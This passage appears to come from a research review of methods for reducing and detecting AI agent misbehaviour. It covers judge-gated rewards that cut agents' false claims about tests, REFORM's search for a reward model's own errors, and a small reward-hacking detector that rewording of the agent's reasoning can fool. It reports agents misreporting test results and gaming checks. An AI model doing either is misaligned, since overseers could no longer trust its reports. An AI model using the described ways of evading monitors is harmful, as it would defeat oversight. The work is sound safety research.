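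They began by collecting a small model's mistakes in 2,017 practice environments. Language models flagged 12,746 wrong steps and sorted them into types. Eight common types, including false claims about tests, accounted for 52.1% of the mistakes. Training then started from points just before such a mistake, so that the agent had many chances to act differently. The new reward was:

reward = 1 if the tests pass and the judge finds that the agent avoided the listed misbehaviour; otherwise 0

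The judge, another language model, read the agent's next five steps.

Tian and colleagues measured four of the misbehaviours at new starting points. They became 43% to 57% less frequent on average, depending on which model judged them. False claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% according to the judge used in training, and from 29.8% to 11.7% according to a second judge that was not used in the reward. The second result makes it less likely that the agent had merely learned to score well with the first judge.

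TMax-4B, a version of the same model trained only to pass the tests, still made false claims in 22.5% of cases, according to the first judge. The rate at which it printed binary files as text rose from 4.1% before training to 21.9% after, while the new method kept this rate at about 5%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the judge's contribution, because TMax-4B also trained on different tasks and always from the beginning. Adding the judge raised the score on one set of terminal tasks by 6.5 points, but Tian and colleagues don't report misbehaviour rates with and without it. They trained only one base model, once per method. Under the stricter reward, 42.2% of groups of attempts had no success to learn from, compared with 27.3% when a similar model trained only to pass the tests.

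Requiring the judge's approval as well as passed tests can only take reward away. This helps when tests are too lenient, but a correct fix with the wrong function name would still earn 0.

### Searching a reward model for its own errors

Many language-model tasks have no tests, so developers train a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of responses. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduced REFORM, which uses a reward model to find responses that the same model scores wrongly.

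To find a good response with a low score, REFORM starts with a policy that usually writes good responses. The policy suggests several likely next words, or parts of words, and REFORM picks the candidate y that minimises:

reward model's score for the text so far plus y − α × log(probability of y)

The second term keeps the text readable, and α sets its weight. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would favour unlikely words.) REFORM looks for bad responses with high scores by reversing the search and using a policy trained on the opposite preferences.

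REFORM applies this to 5% of the training pairs. It keeps a new response only if the response's score puts the pair in the wrong order, then retrains the reward model on the original and new pairs. Unlike preference-based reward repair, it needs no new human judgements.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained models on responses with added padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. On average, these changes misled them less often than they misled the original models, although capital letters misled the retrained models slightly more often. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

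The search relies on the policies to write responses that really are good or bad. These policies learned from the same preferences as the reward model, so if people never considered something in their comparisons, neither policy is likely to reveal it. Pathmanathan and Huang also acknowledge that the method can't find every error or identify the causes of those it finds.

### Cheap detection and its dependence on reasoning

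Having a large language model read everything an agent does is expensive. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a detector with about 14 million parameters on recordings of terminal agents. It caught 83% of hacks while wrongly flagging 5% of the other runs. Its AUROC was 0.947 (guessing would give 0.5). A GPT-5.4 judge had an AUROC of 0.951 on a slightly easier selection of runs and caught 71% of hacks at the same false alarm rate. The researchers roughly estimate that the small detector costs one ten-thousandth as much per run.

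A 5% false-alarm rate is high if hacking is rare. Among 10,000 runs, 100 of them hacks, the detector would flag 83 of the hacks and 495 honest runs, so only about one flag in seven would be right. The detector could still help choose which runs a more expensive judge should read.

The detector depends heavily on the agent's written reasoning. Without that text, its AUROC fell to 0.62. A version trained only on commands and their results reached 0.76. Large language models that read the recordings without the reasoning had an AUROC of about 0.92, so the commands contain more evidence than either version of the detector used.

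Rewording can also fool the detector. When another model rewrote the reasoning of 30 detected hacks in neutral language, 7 escaped detection. The detector also has to learn from labelled hacks, and those in its training data came from agents instructed to hack. Explicit references to hacking were edited out of these recordings, but the agents were still reasoning about how to get around a check. A model that discusses its word limit and then exceeds it would probably give the detector much less evidence.
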